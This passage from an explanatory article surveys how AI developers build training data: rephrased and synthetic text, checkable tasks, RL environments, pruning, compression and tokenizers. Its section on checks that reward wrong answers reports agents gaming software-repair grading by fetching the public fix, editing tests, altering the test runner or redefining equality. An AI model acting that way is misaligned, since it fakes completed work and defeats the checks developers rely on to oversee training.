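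Measuring whole groups takes a lot of compute, since each measurement requires a training run. Jiao and Xiong prove a bound that shows where it is worth the trouble:

|average individual score − group score| ≤ (β × η² ÷ 2) × σ².

Here η is the size of the training step, β measures how sharply the reference loss curves, and σ² is how much the gradients differ within the group. The average of the texts' scores is close to the group's true score when they all push the model in the same direction, but the error can be larger the more their directions differ. Measuring only the 20% of groups with the most varied gradients, and using a rough individual score for the rest, recovered 75% of the groups in the true top tenth, while measuring a random 20% recovered 20% of them.

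### Why Microsoft refuses synthetic text

Microsoft AI uses no model-written text in pretraining or mid-training. Its main argument is that distillation, or training a model to imitate another, teaches abilities faster but leaves them less robust and harder to steer in a long run of reinforcement learning. It wants the base model to learn from human knowledge, and it markets the model as trained on "clean, enterprise-grade data".

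The argument about imitation applies more strongly to copied reasoning or textbooks written from scratch than to rephrasing. If rephrasing worked mainly by passing on a stronger model's abilities, larger generators would help much more than they do. Still, a generator's habits of style get into the text, and a company that wants to shape its model's behaviour itself may have good reason to avoid them. Microsoft's account of pretraining includes no comparison run with synthetic text, so the claim about robustness is a hypothesis.

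Microsoft's results with MAI-Thinking-1 show that a strong model does not need synthetic pretraining text. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs. But Microsoft had 29.2 trillion unique tokens, more than most developers can collect.

The results don't show that human text is better. Microsoft compared its base model with others on private text, in bits per byte:

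| Private text | Microsoft | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.2441 | 0.2478 | 0.2401 |
| Questions and answers | 0.4421 | 0.4459 | 0.4344 |
| Science and engineering | 0.3978 | 0.4038 | 0.3939 |
| Mathematics | 0.3844 | 0.3853 | 0.3788 |

Kimi K2, which did train on rephrased text, is slightly behind on all four, but it used less than half of Microsoft's training compute, which could easily explain the gap. Sirovatka and colleagues credit Trinity's good results to DatologyAI's curation as a whole. They did not train a version without the synthetic text, so the effect of that text can't be separated from the rest of the curation.

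Mathematics would be the natural place for Microsoft to test its policy. About 1.3 trillion of the mathematics tokens in its run were repeats. Replacing them with rewrites from a 3-billion-parameter model would take about 8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly 0.1% of the pretraining compute.

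## Creating new problems, solutions and agent records that can be checked

Rephrasing requires source documents, and for many skills hardly any exist. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and a software project's history records the final fix but not the searching and failed tests that came before it. Developers who want a model to learn from these missing steps have to generate them, usually with another model, and then check whether they are correct.

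### Textbooks from a list of topics

Microsoft's Phi models were the first serious attempt to pretrain on text that a model wrote from its own knowledge. According to Tramel, Phi-1 (2023) had 1.3 billion parameters and about 7 billion tokens of training text, yet it solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and rivalled models ten times its size. The original paper, *Textbooks Are All You Need*, reports that about 6 billion of those tokens were filtered code from the web and GPT-3.5 wrote the other 1 billion, so filtering contributed to the result too. Tramel counts all 7 billion as synthetic textbooks.

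Later that year, Phi-2 was trained on a corpus of about 250 billion tokens, part synthetic and part filtered web text. The training data for Phi-4 (2024) included about 400 billion synthetic tokens, roughly 40% of the mixture. Phi-4 beat the much larger GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics.

This is still far short of the 30 trillion tokens in a run like Microsoft's, and the method is hard to extend because the developer needs a list of topics to write about. If the list has 100,000 topics and each generated passage has 1,000 tokens, a corpus the size of Cosmopedia, the open imitation of Phi's textbooks, would need 250 passages per topic to reach 25 billion tokens. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need 100,000 passages per topic, and the generator would start repeating itself long before that. A longer list helps, but Tramel points out that there is no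 end to the things a model should know, and that any list omits abilities users expect but never name.

Generators also tend to repeat subjects. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay hosted on Hugging Face, reports a quick test in which Claude wrote four short stories about a historic event, and three were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Putting a different Wikipedia article in each prompt gives the generator a new subject and accurate facts to use, which is close to rephrasing existing text. The training data for later Phi models also included web text again.

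Developers can use a source passage to create a new problem as well as a rewrite. For its Nemotron 3 Nano model, NVIDIA had a language model read a passage about science and write a hard question based on it. A model then answered the question without seeing the passage, so it had to reason instead of copying. According to Tramel, this produced 9 million examples in eight subjects. The model's reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer, so the developer needs a way to check it.

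### Generate, check, keep

The procedure that most developers now rely on looks like this:

1. Write or collect a task that comes with a way to check the result, such as a known answer, a set of software tests or a program that verifies proofs.
2. Have the model attempt the task many times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
3. Check every attempt.
4. Keep the attempts that pass.
5. Train the model on them, and start again with the improved model.

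Generating training data that can be checked works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains for mathematics and code. When no program can check an answer, a grading model can compare it with a reference answer or a list of criteria, called a rubric, but this is less reliable.

If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 64 attempts, this gives:

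| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 20 |
| 1% | 47% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 1,000 |

With 64 attempts at each task, a model that succeeds 5% of the time gets at least one success to learn from on nearly every task, while a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time gets none on 94% of them. More attempts don't help a model that never succeeds, because the loop makes rare successes common by training on them.

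Human experts can supply the first worked solutions. If training on a few hundred of them raises the model's success rate from 0.1% to 5%, each further success takes an average of 20 attempts instead of 1,000, and the loop can continue with the model's own solutions. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says this is why AI companies buy expert examples in every field they want a model to be good at.

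Experts are not always necessary at this point. Microsoft AI started its reinforcement learning from a model that had never trained on reasoning traces, the written-out thinking of reasoning models. It used a short prompt to tell the model to think before answering, and the model's reasoning grew longer over thousands of training steps. The model had already trained several times on a large body of mathematics, so it probably solved some of the problems from the start. A company that wants a model to prepare securities filings can't assume that its model will start out able to do some of the tasks.

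### Learning from failures too

Reinforcement learning runs the same loop in short cycles, but it also uses the attempts that fail. Microsoft has the model attempt a problem 128 times and gives each attempt i an advantage,

A_i = (R_i − mean) ÷ standard deviation,

where R_i is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 128 rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 32 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely.

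If a model's attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, there is no difference between them to learn from. Microsoft therefore has the model attempt each problem 16 times and continues to 128 only if between 5% and 80% of those attempts succeed. It then trains on the problem only if the success rate over all 128 is between 10% and 80%. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time would almost always yield at least one correct solution to keep in 128 attempts, but it would usually fail this second filter. Because Microsoft measures success with the current model, a problem that is too hard early in the run can become usable later.

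### Questions from textbooks and papers

Microsoft collected more than 5 million science and mathematics questions with answers, of which about 550,000 form the hardest part. They come from textbooks, academic PDFs, forums, competition archives and vendors. Mathematics makes up 58.5%, physics 13.2% and chemistry 10.9%.

Much of the work is matching questions to answers. A textbook may print an exercise at the end of a chapter and its solution 300 pages later, so software proposes likely matches based on numbering and meaning, and a language model picks one and checks it. Microsoft also turns most multiple-choice questions into open ones, because guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, which would reward bad reasoning. Proofs are hard to check automatically, so it also rewrites them as questions with a definite answer. It does each conversion three times and drops the question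 if the versions don't agree.

Answer keys contain mistakes, and training against a wrong key rewards wrong answers. Microsoft has four models of different ability attempt every problem. If the strongest model rarely matches the key, a judge model compares the key's answer with the strongest model's most common answer, shown in random order. Microsoft drops the problem if the judge picks the model's answer, and otherwise keeps it as a hard problem. This should catch many bad keys, but if the judge and the solver make the same mistake, the filter will remove problems with correct keys that would have been especially useful.

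### Repairs from code repositories

Software is a rich source of checkable tasks because programmers write tests anyway. Microsoft starts with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and tries to turn each one into a task. The task provides the project as it was before the change, along with a description of the problem to fix.

| After this step | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
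| Collecting public pull requests from GitHub | 102 million |
| Keeping accepted changes to fewer than 15 files, with new tests and a linked problem report | 4.87 million |
| Having an AI agent build a working copy of the old project | 2.08 million |
| Running the tests with and without the fix | 745,452 |
| Verifying the task under training conditions | 265,617 |

About one pull request in 384 remains after all the steps. In the main step, shown in the fourth row, Microsoft runs the new tests on the old code, then applies the programmer's fix and runs them again. The model's repair must pass the tests that failed before the fix and passed after it, which check whether the problem is gone, and the tests that passed both times, which check whether everything else still works. Finally, Microsoft confirms several times that an empty change fails and the programmer's fix passes, and removes tasks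 whose tests give random results.

A task can pass all of these checks and still be unfair. Some problem reports are as vague as "fix things", and only the hidden tests show what the programmer intended. In these cases, an agent reads the code and the tests, then rewrites the description to specify what the tests require without giving away the solution.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes SWE-rebench, a smaller public project with similar methods. It got 21,336 tasks from 450,000 pull requests, or just under 5%. The article also reports that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Microsoft's set of 265,617 tasks is almost eleven times as large.

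A software project that runs can supply more tasks than its programmers' own changes provide. Microsoft takes working copies of projects whose original tasks failed its quality checks and has models write new problems and tests for them. SWE-smith, which Kourabi and Patel also describe, breaks working code on purpose. A language model inserts a subtle error or undoes an old fix, or a program removes a loop. The result becomes a task if at least one existing test then fails. Real pull requests are better evidence of the mistakes people make, but planted bugs can cover every part of the code.

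### Simulated offices and websites

Tasks such as booking a trip or updating an inventory don't come with tests, so developers build small imitations of the software. Microsoft's pipeline starts with a plain-English description of, for example, a travel agency. Models write the tools an agent can call, such as a flight search, and fill a database with invented customers and flights. The pipeline then works backwards, generating a plausible sequence of tool calls and then writing a customer request that the sequence would satisfy, so each task comes with a solution. It runs the sequence to check that it works, and removes tasks that are too similar to others.

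This produced more than 150 environments and 130,000 tasks. Some environments offer over 50 tools, and some tasks need none of them, because otherwise the model would learn to call tools even when they don't help. After an attempt, software can check, for example, whether the database contains the right booking, while a grading model judges what is harder to specify. Text like the record of an attempt, which contains the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the results, almost never appears on the web.

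### The market for experts and environments

Developers buy a lot of this material. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling training environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. A working copy of a website such as DoorDash costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. A few hundred sites therefore cost only a few million dollars, and a laboratory can reuse them for later models. Developers also save the records of old runs and use them in mid-training.

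Expert labour is a much bigger business. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, before Meta absorbed most of it and several other laboratories stopped buying from it. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge, now one of the largest suppliers, earns close to $1 billion a year. These firms hire doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers, usually for at least three months, to design tasks, write reference solutions and rubrics, and sometimes grade the results.

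The work can be very specific. Dwarkesh Patel mentions advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic reviews of company mergers. He estimates that each skill takes hundreds of experts. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, partly to keep prices down, while OpenAI uses fewer vendors, spends more and is building its own team of experts. They also think Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai in China.

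These purchases make the final training data harder to study than web text. Anyone can download Common Crawl, but most environment companies sell under exclusive contracts. Prime Intellect, which publishes its environments, is an exception.

### Is reinforcement learning a way of making data?

Dwarkesh Patel argues that reinforcement learning uses compute to find attempts that pass a check, then trains the model to predict them, much as pretraining trains it to predict web text. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and he attributes most of the recent progress to more and better data that covers more tasks.

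His evidence includes the amount of data models need. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Microsoft's pretraining run used 150,000 times as many. He also points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He takes this short gap as a sign that data matters more than unpublished training tricks, because rivals can copy data through a model's public outputs but can't copy the tricks that way.

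When a reinforcement-learning run collapsed, or a better base model became available, Microsoft took records of successful attempts from the old run and trained a fresh model to predict them. On the order of a million records were enough to match the old model's performance. For a fixed number of tokens, a wider variety of problems helped more than extra solutions to the same problems. Records from several late checkpoints also worked better than records from the last one alone, perhaps because they were more varied.

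But someone had to run reinforcement learning to get those records, and good answers alone can't teach a model everything. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* notes that a model that only imitates good answers never learns which answers to avoid. It also can't learn the limits of its own knowledge from someone else's answers, whereas reinforcement learning can reward it for admitting uncertainty on questions it tends to get wrong. The essay otherwise agrees with Patel that data is the bottleneck, and it leaves open whether reinforcement learning is needed for long tasks.

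A more serious objection to the claim about wider data is that training on one kind of task can improve a model's performance on another. Microsoft found that adding mathematics, science and programming-contest problems to the training of its software agent made the run more stable and improved the agent's multi-step coding and tool use. Practice with tools and repairs, however, neither helped nor harmed its performance on single-answer science problems.

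In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel describes how optimists extend this point. A company trains a model once and uses it in billions of sessions, so slow learning during training may not matter much. The finished model's ability to learn within a session, from the documents and errors in front of it, matters more, and it has improved as reinforcement learning has grown. Patel considers it an open question how far this goes.

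I would put more weight on the objection if the known transfer covered a greater distance.

 Mathematics and programming have a lot in common, and Microsoft gives no figures for the size of the effect.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic has since published figures on how much a model can gain after pretraining. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released the company's pretraining losses in reply to a proposal from OpenAI to use loss as a shared limit on AI progress. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports these comparisons between loss and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

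| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the Claude and OpenAI losses are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own text. The Sonnet models gained 10 points and OpenAI's models gained 22, both with almost no change in loss. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the same base model as GPT-4o, which would explain why their losses are so close. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

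Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. The figures don't separate the effect of a wider range of tasks from the effects of more compute or a better training method, so they only partly support Dwarkesh Patel's argument.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, emphasizes pretraining. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes reinforcement learning as one of several ways to draw out abilities that a base model already has, and links recent advances in mathematics and cybersecurity to losses below 0.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the same chart as evidence that the balance between pretraining and later training has shifted over time. He argues that nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later training, because OpenAI's loss hardly changed, but the loss has fallen again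 since GPT-5.3.

The two views are compatible, because the loop can only build on a model that sometimes succeeds. Tramel cites an experiment by Syeda Nahida Akter and colleagues (2025), who pretrained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. For one model, a fifth of the text was reasoning data. After the same later training stages, including reinforcement learning, the model with reasoning data solved 32.4% of a set of programming-contest problems, compared with 13.2% for the model without it.

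### Checks that reward wrong answers

A check that is slightly too lenient does the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and 2% of the wrong ones:

| Model's true success rate | Share of accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the developer would mostly be training the model to pass the check without solving the task. The same check is nearly harmless on easy tasks, so testing it on those would not reveal the problem.

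Agents also find ways to pass without doing the work, which developers call reward hacking. Microsoft uses a language model to monitor attempts at software repair, and people review the attempts it flags. Some agents searched the internet for the original fix, which is public. Others looked for it in the project's version history or changed the tests. Microsoft now restricts internet access, deletes every later version from the history, and hides the new tests until grading. It also restores any test files the agent has edited. An agent can still alter the program that runs the tests, or redefine what counts as equal so that every comparison succeeds, and Microsoft has no complete defence against these methods.

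Grading models can miss serious faults. Microsoft trained one on human preferences to score answers from 1 to 5. In an audit, it gave 3 or more to 87.8% of the answers that broke the company's safety policy. Microsoft therefore uses a separate judge to look for violations, and any answer with a violation gets the minimum reward. For writing style, Microsoft found that a scale of 0 to 2 worked better than a finer one and was harder to exploit.

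### Narrow tasks and familiar formats

Checkable tasks are not a representative sample of useful work. Microsoft's pipeline for pull requests excludes changes to 15 or more files and projects without tests, so a model trained on its tasks gets little practice at redesigning a large program. The pipeline's tests also don't show whether a repair will be easy to maintain in five years.

Some work is easy to check but hard to practise. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of online shopping. Software can tell whether an order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same purchase, so the developer has to build a copy of the shop. Nobody can build a realistic copy of a court case or an election, and the real ones happen once and take months.

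Confirming a scientific theory can take even longer. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (2026), also by Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of ancient Athenians who rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun because nearby stars did not appear to shift over the year. Astronomers first measured that shift in 1838, so a training run that rewarded only confirmed predictions would have marked the correct theory wrong for about two thousand years.

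Developers also tend to create tasks that resemble their tests. They use a benchmark to find a model's weakness, generate material to fix it, and measure the result on the same benchmark. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* says the resulting model fits the type and format of the questions, even if it has never seen the answers, and then disappoints people who use it for something else. Removing copied questions doesn't prevent this. Microsoft's software tasks have the same form as SWE-bench, with a real project, a problem report and hidden tests, so its score on SWE-Bench Pro is better evidence of skill at repairs of that kind than at software work in general.

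## Compressing data so that fewer tokens teach as much

While rephrasing and generated tasks make a corpus larger, compression aims to teach a model the same abilities with fewer tokens, which would save training compute. Researchers use the word for four different methods: discarding examples that add little, rewriting documents more densely, computing a tiny artificial dataset, and using a tokenizer with longer tokens.

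### Pruning

Pruning goes further than removing duplicates by also discarding original examples that add little to what the model learns from the rest. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) made the best-known case for it in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. When error follows a power law, reducing it from 3% to 2% can take ten times as many examples, because most new examples repeat what the model has already learned. With well-chosen examples, they argue, error can fall exponentially, meaning that each additional batch of the same size cuts it by the same percentage.

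A toy problem shows how a few well-chosen examples can teach as much as many random ones. Suppose a model has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1, and each example is a point labeled "above" or "below". A thousand random points leave a gap of about 0.002 around the threshold. If each new point falls in the middle of the remaining gap, ten points narrow it to 0.001. But a developer who has to find those ten points in an existing collection needs a thousand or more to choose from, so the collection has to grow much faster than the selection.

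Sorscher and colleagues worked this out mathematically for a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. They first train a rough version, use it to measure how far each example lies from the boundary, and train a new perceptron on the examples they keep. The closer an example is to the boundary, the harder it is. If the developer always keeps the same fraction of the pool, even the hardest examples, the error soon returns to the old power law. For the error to keep falling faster than that, the developer must keep a smaller fraction as the pool grows.

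Which examples to keep depends on how much data there is. With plenty of data, it is best to keep the hard examples, because the model learns the easy ones anyway. With little data, it is better to keep the easy ones. Keeping the hard ones then does worse than choosing at random, because the model gets fine detail about the boundary between classes before it knows roughly where that boundary is. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves both parts of this rule in a similar mathematical setting, using a slightly modified strategy for keeping hard examples.

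The exponential gain also requires a nearly perfect ranking. If the rough perceptron's boundary is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%.

In experiments on three image collections, Sorscher and colleagues saw error fall faster than a power law. But on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best methods could discard only about 20% of the images without loss, and most of the methods tested did worse. ImageNet's creators had already removed many uninformative images, which left less to prune. A model that had already trained on a larger image collection did as well with 10% of a smaller dataset as with all of it.

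*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), a reply, argues that methods that score examples one at a time fail when they keep 30% or less of the data. The exponential gain is supposed to appear in that range.

Methods for language models use the same general idea, but they have not publicly shown the same change in scaling. Influence methods such as OPUS choose text for what it adds, and OPUS reported an eightfold reduction in compute on a small model. But a fixed reduction only shifts the loss curve. To beat a power law, the reduction has to keep growing with the size of the run, and none of the language-model results described so far establishes that it does.

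There are also reasons to expect smaller gains from pruning text. The web text that is hardest to predict is often garbled, so difficulty is a poor guide to value. Supply is also limited. RefinedWeb's rules would leave about 31 trillion tokens of DCLM's pool, so a developer who wants 30 trillion tokens of web text can't keep only a small and shrinking fraction of what remains.

Unpublished work may have got further. Ari Morcos, who co-wrote the 2022 paper with Sorscher, now runs DatologyAI. In a 2026 talk, *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, he called the paper a proof of principle and said that commercial incentives discourage companies from publishing valuable curation methods. That incentive is real, though Morcos sells such methods and so has a reason to suggest that the best ones are secret.

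### Denser text

A developer can also keep every document and have a model shorten it. Take this line from an invented worked solution:

> Let us consider the equation x + 3 = 7. Subtracting 3 from both sides, we therefore obtain x = 4.

A condensed version is "x + 3 = 7, so x = 4". It keeps the result and drops the padding, but it also drops the reason for the step. A model early in training might need that reason, even though a reader who knows algebra wouldn't.

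*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) measures this trade-off on solutions to competition mathematics problems. A typical solution shrank from about 2,100 characters to 590 when a model rewrote it as briefly as possible. The researchers then used Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to compress both versions losslessly. The long version compressed to 5.3% of its size and the short one to 9.5%, so each remaining character carried about 1.8 times as much information. The paper reports that total compressed size fell by roughly 40%, although these typical figures imply about 50%. The rewriting therefore removed a lot of information as well as padding. Some of that information was only the choice of wording, but the measurement doesn't distinguish it from useful reasoning.

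In *BeyondWeb*'s tests, models trained on plain summaries of web text did better than models trained a second time on the same text, but much worse than models trained on varied rewrites. Density therefore seems to account for the smaller part of the benefit of rewriting. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the tests show that summaries are more useful per token than repeated text. They don't show whether a corpus cut to a quarter of its length could replace the original.

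Condensing a text probably does the most harm to details that appear only once and to explanations that a weak model still needs. It can also remove useful repetition. If an article mentions a date three times and its summary mentions it once, the model gets a third as much practice at recalling it. Keeping the original alongside the summary avoids these losses but makes the corpus longer.

Training on concise text may save compute when the model is used, because models imitate the length of the answers they train on. Morcos reports that DatologyAI's models for images and text roughly match Alibaba's Qwen3.5 while using 35 times fewer operations per correct answer. The two companies developed their models separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shorter answers.

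### Dataset distillation

Dataset distillation is the most ambitious kind of compression. Instead of choosing or rewriting examples, software computes a tiny artificial dataset from which a model learns as much as it would from the full one. (It is different from distilling one model into another.) If D is the real dataset and S the artificial one, the aim is to

minimise L(θ*(S), D) over S, where θ*(S) = the θ that minimises L(θ, S).

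Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss of a model on a dataset. The problem has two levels because every candidate S requires its own training run:

1. Start with a small set of random or real examples.
2. Train a model on them.
3. Measure the trained model's loss on the real data.
4. Work out how a small change to each number in the artificial examples would have changed that loss, and adjust them to lower it.
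5. Repeat with the new examples.

This can work very well on simple images. In the 2018 paper that introduced the method, Tongzhou Wang and colleagues compressed 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits into ten artificial ones, one per digit. A network trained on those ten came close to the accuracy it would reach with the full set, provided it started from the parameters for which they had optimised the pictures.

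Step 4 uses the most computing resources because it has to trace the effect of each change through the whole training run. The direct way is to store the parameters after every training step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that takes 2 terabytes per step, or 2,000 terabytes for a run of a thousand steps. Software can store only some of these copies and recompute the rest, but that takes more compute. *FOSTER* (2026), which distils records of users' choices for recommendation systems, uses an approximation that needs fewer resources. It found that adjusting the data and a single model together produced data that failed on newly trained models, so it resets the model every few rounds.

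Text is harder to optimise than images because software can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the loss falls, but it can't change a word by a small amount. According to *TAKE* (2026), early methods avoided this problem by optimising embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. The results are not readable text and are closely tied to one model design. A later method, DiLM, has a language model write readable candidates and selects those whose gradients best match the gradients of the full corpus. This produces usable text, but matching gradients at a few points in training is only a rough substitute for matching the finished model.

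Most of this work uses small models and simple classification tasks, according to *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (2025). A model needs far less information to sort reviews into positive and negative than to answer questions about the world, so success at sorting reviews is weak evidence that these methods would work for question answering.

No public evidence shows how much the leading laboratories condense their text, or whether they use dataset distillation. *BeyondWeb* lists GPT-5 and Grok among the models whose developers have reported using or benefiting from rephrased text, but rephrasing can either lengthen or shorten a document.

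### Longer tokens

A tokenizer can reduce the number of tokens without changing the text. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. For example, it merges "t" and "he" into "the". BPE normally doesn't merge across spaces, so even a common phrase takes at least one token per word.

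Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) remove that restriction in *SuperBPE*. Their tokenizer first learns ordinary tokens and then, for the last part of its vocabulary, allows merges across spaces, so "by the way" can become one token. Take the sentence

> By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way.

Ordinary BPE cuts a 40-byte example sentence into 13 tokens (eleven words, a comma and a full stop), or about 3.1 bytes per token. SuperBPE cuts it into 7 tokens, or about 5.7 bytes per token. Over a large body of text, SuperBPE uses up to 33% fewer tokens than BPE when both have vocabularies of 200,000 tokens.

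Liu and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters and equal compute, one using BPE and the other SuperBPE. Because SuperBPE's tokens are longer, its model was trained on about 41% more text. The SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% on 30 tests, against 39.8% for the BPE model, and takes 27% less compute to run on the same text. But nearly all the gain comes from the 12 multiple-choice tests, and the average gain on the other 18 is about 0.3 points. The SuperBPE model may have learned sooner to handle the multiple-choice format, which is often difficult for small models. The SuperBPE model's loss was slightly worse, at 0.7482 bits per byte against 0.7465.

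A much larger study points the same way on loss. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained about 1,300 models for *Compute Optimal Tokenization*. These are the lowest losses they reached with each tokenizer, in bits per byte:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | BPE with 90% of its vocabulary disabled (3.71 bytes per token) | Ordinary BPE (4.57) | SuperBPE (6.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0819 | 1.0635 | 1.0682 |
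| 10²⁰ | 0.9554 | 0.9461 | 0.9532 |
| 10²¹ | 0.8665 | 0.8659 | 0.8763 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.8466 | 0.8479 | 0.8582 |

SuperBPE does worse than ordinary BPE at every budget, and at the largest one the shortest tokens in the table are slightly ahead. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that shorter tokens help because the model does more computation on the same text. Their fitted curves also favour shorter tokens as compute grows, but give different best lengths for a frontier model. Extrapolated to Microsoft's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, one curve gives about 2.5 bytes per token and the other about 1.

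They also found that the best amount of English text stays near 60 bytes per parameter, whatever the tokenizer. A tokenizer that halves the number of tokens therefore doesn't halve the text a model needs. The best token length depends on the language. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, it was 3.7 bytes for English and 8.1 for Hindi, and popular tokenizers split Hindi into tokens that are much too short.

At least one leading laboratory has moved towards shorter tokens. Anthropic said that the new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 improves how the model processes text, and that it turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as the previous tokenizer did. The company did not say whether training efficiency was a reason for the change.

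### How much a model can hold

A model can store only a limited amount of information, however dense its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this limit in *Physics of Language Models* by training models on invented biographies. They generated the facts at random, so they knew exactly how much information each contained. For example, a birth date with 67,200 possible values holds about 16 bits.

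After enough training, models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter across a wide range of sizes and designs. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold 14 billion bits, which by one estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Mixture-of-experts models stored only about 1.3 times less per parameter, counting all their parameters. These figures cover simple facts, and nobody has a comparable measure for skills such as writing a proof.

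Models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, mostly in varied wording, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. This need for repetition is a serious obstacle to making a corpus very short. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most 17.6 bits, so 14 billion bits would in principle fit into about 800 million tokens. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, 2,500 times as many. Much of that difference may be repetition that the model needs in order to learn.

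Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the effect of junk data by making seven-eighths of the training text biographies of so many other people that each appeared less than once on average. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, models trained with this junk stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than models trained without it. With 1,000 exposures, they still stored 1.3 times less than models trained without junk on only 100 exposures. Junk that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm.

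These junk biographies looked exactly like the useful ones, while shuffled pages look different from ordinary text. That may explain the apparent conflict with Mohri and colleagues' finding that large models tolerate junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of every useful biography, the 20-fold loss shrank to twofold. They suggest that starting each web document with its site's name would have a similar effect, since a model could learn which sites are worth remembering. The names would make the corpus slightly longer, but the model would learn more from it.

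### Prediction and compression

Predicting text well and compressing it losslessly are mathematically the same task. Arithmetic coding can store a token in almost exactly −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability a model gave that token. For example, a token given a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one given 25% takes 2. These bits add up to the model's total loss on a document, so lowering the loss shortens the compressed file by the same amount, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains. Microsoft's base model, which has a loss of 0.2441 bits per byte on private code, could compress that code to about 3% of its size.

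Even if a long corpus compresses well, a short one can't necessarily replace it for training. The compressed file is short because the model used to compress it already predicts the text well, and nobody can decompress it without that model. A new model couldn't learn much from the file directly, since good compression removes the patterns that next-token prediction relies on. A hundredth statement of the same fact adds almost nothing to the size of a well-compressed corpus, but in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models were still learning from it.

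## Changing the model so that it learns more from the same data

A model's design and training method, as well as the text, affect how many times a fact must appear in training before the model can recall it. A developer can therefore try to lower that number by changing the model instead of the corpus.

A change to the model can save compute, text or both. Microsoft's efficiency gain measures the compute saved. Data efficiency measures the text saved, as how many times more unique text the old recipe would need to match the new one. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, training five models on the same text and averaging their predictions takes five times the compute, which is wasteful if fresh text is available but may be the best option if it isn't.

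Compute has been the tighter limit for most developers so far, but it is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about 3% a year for web text and a fourfold yearly increase in pretraining compute.

### Unlimited compute, limited text

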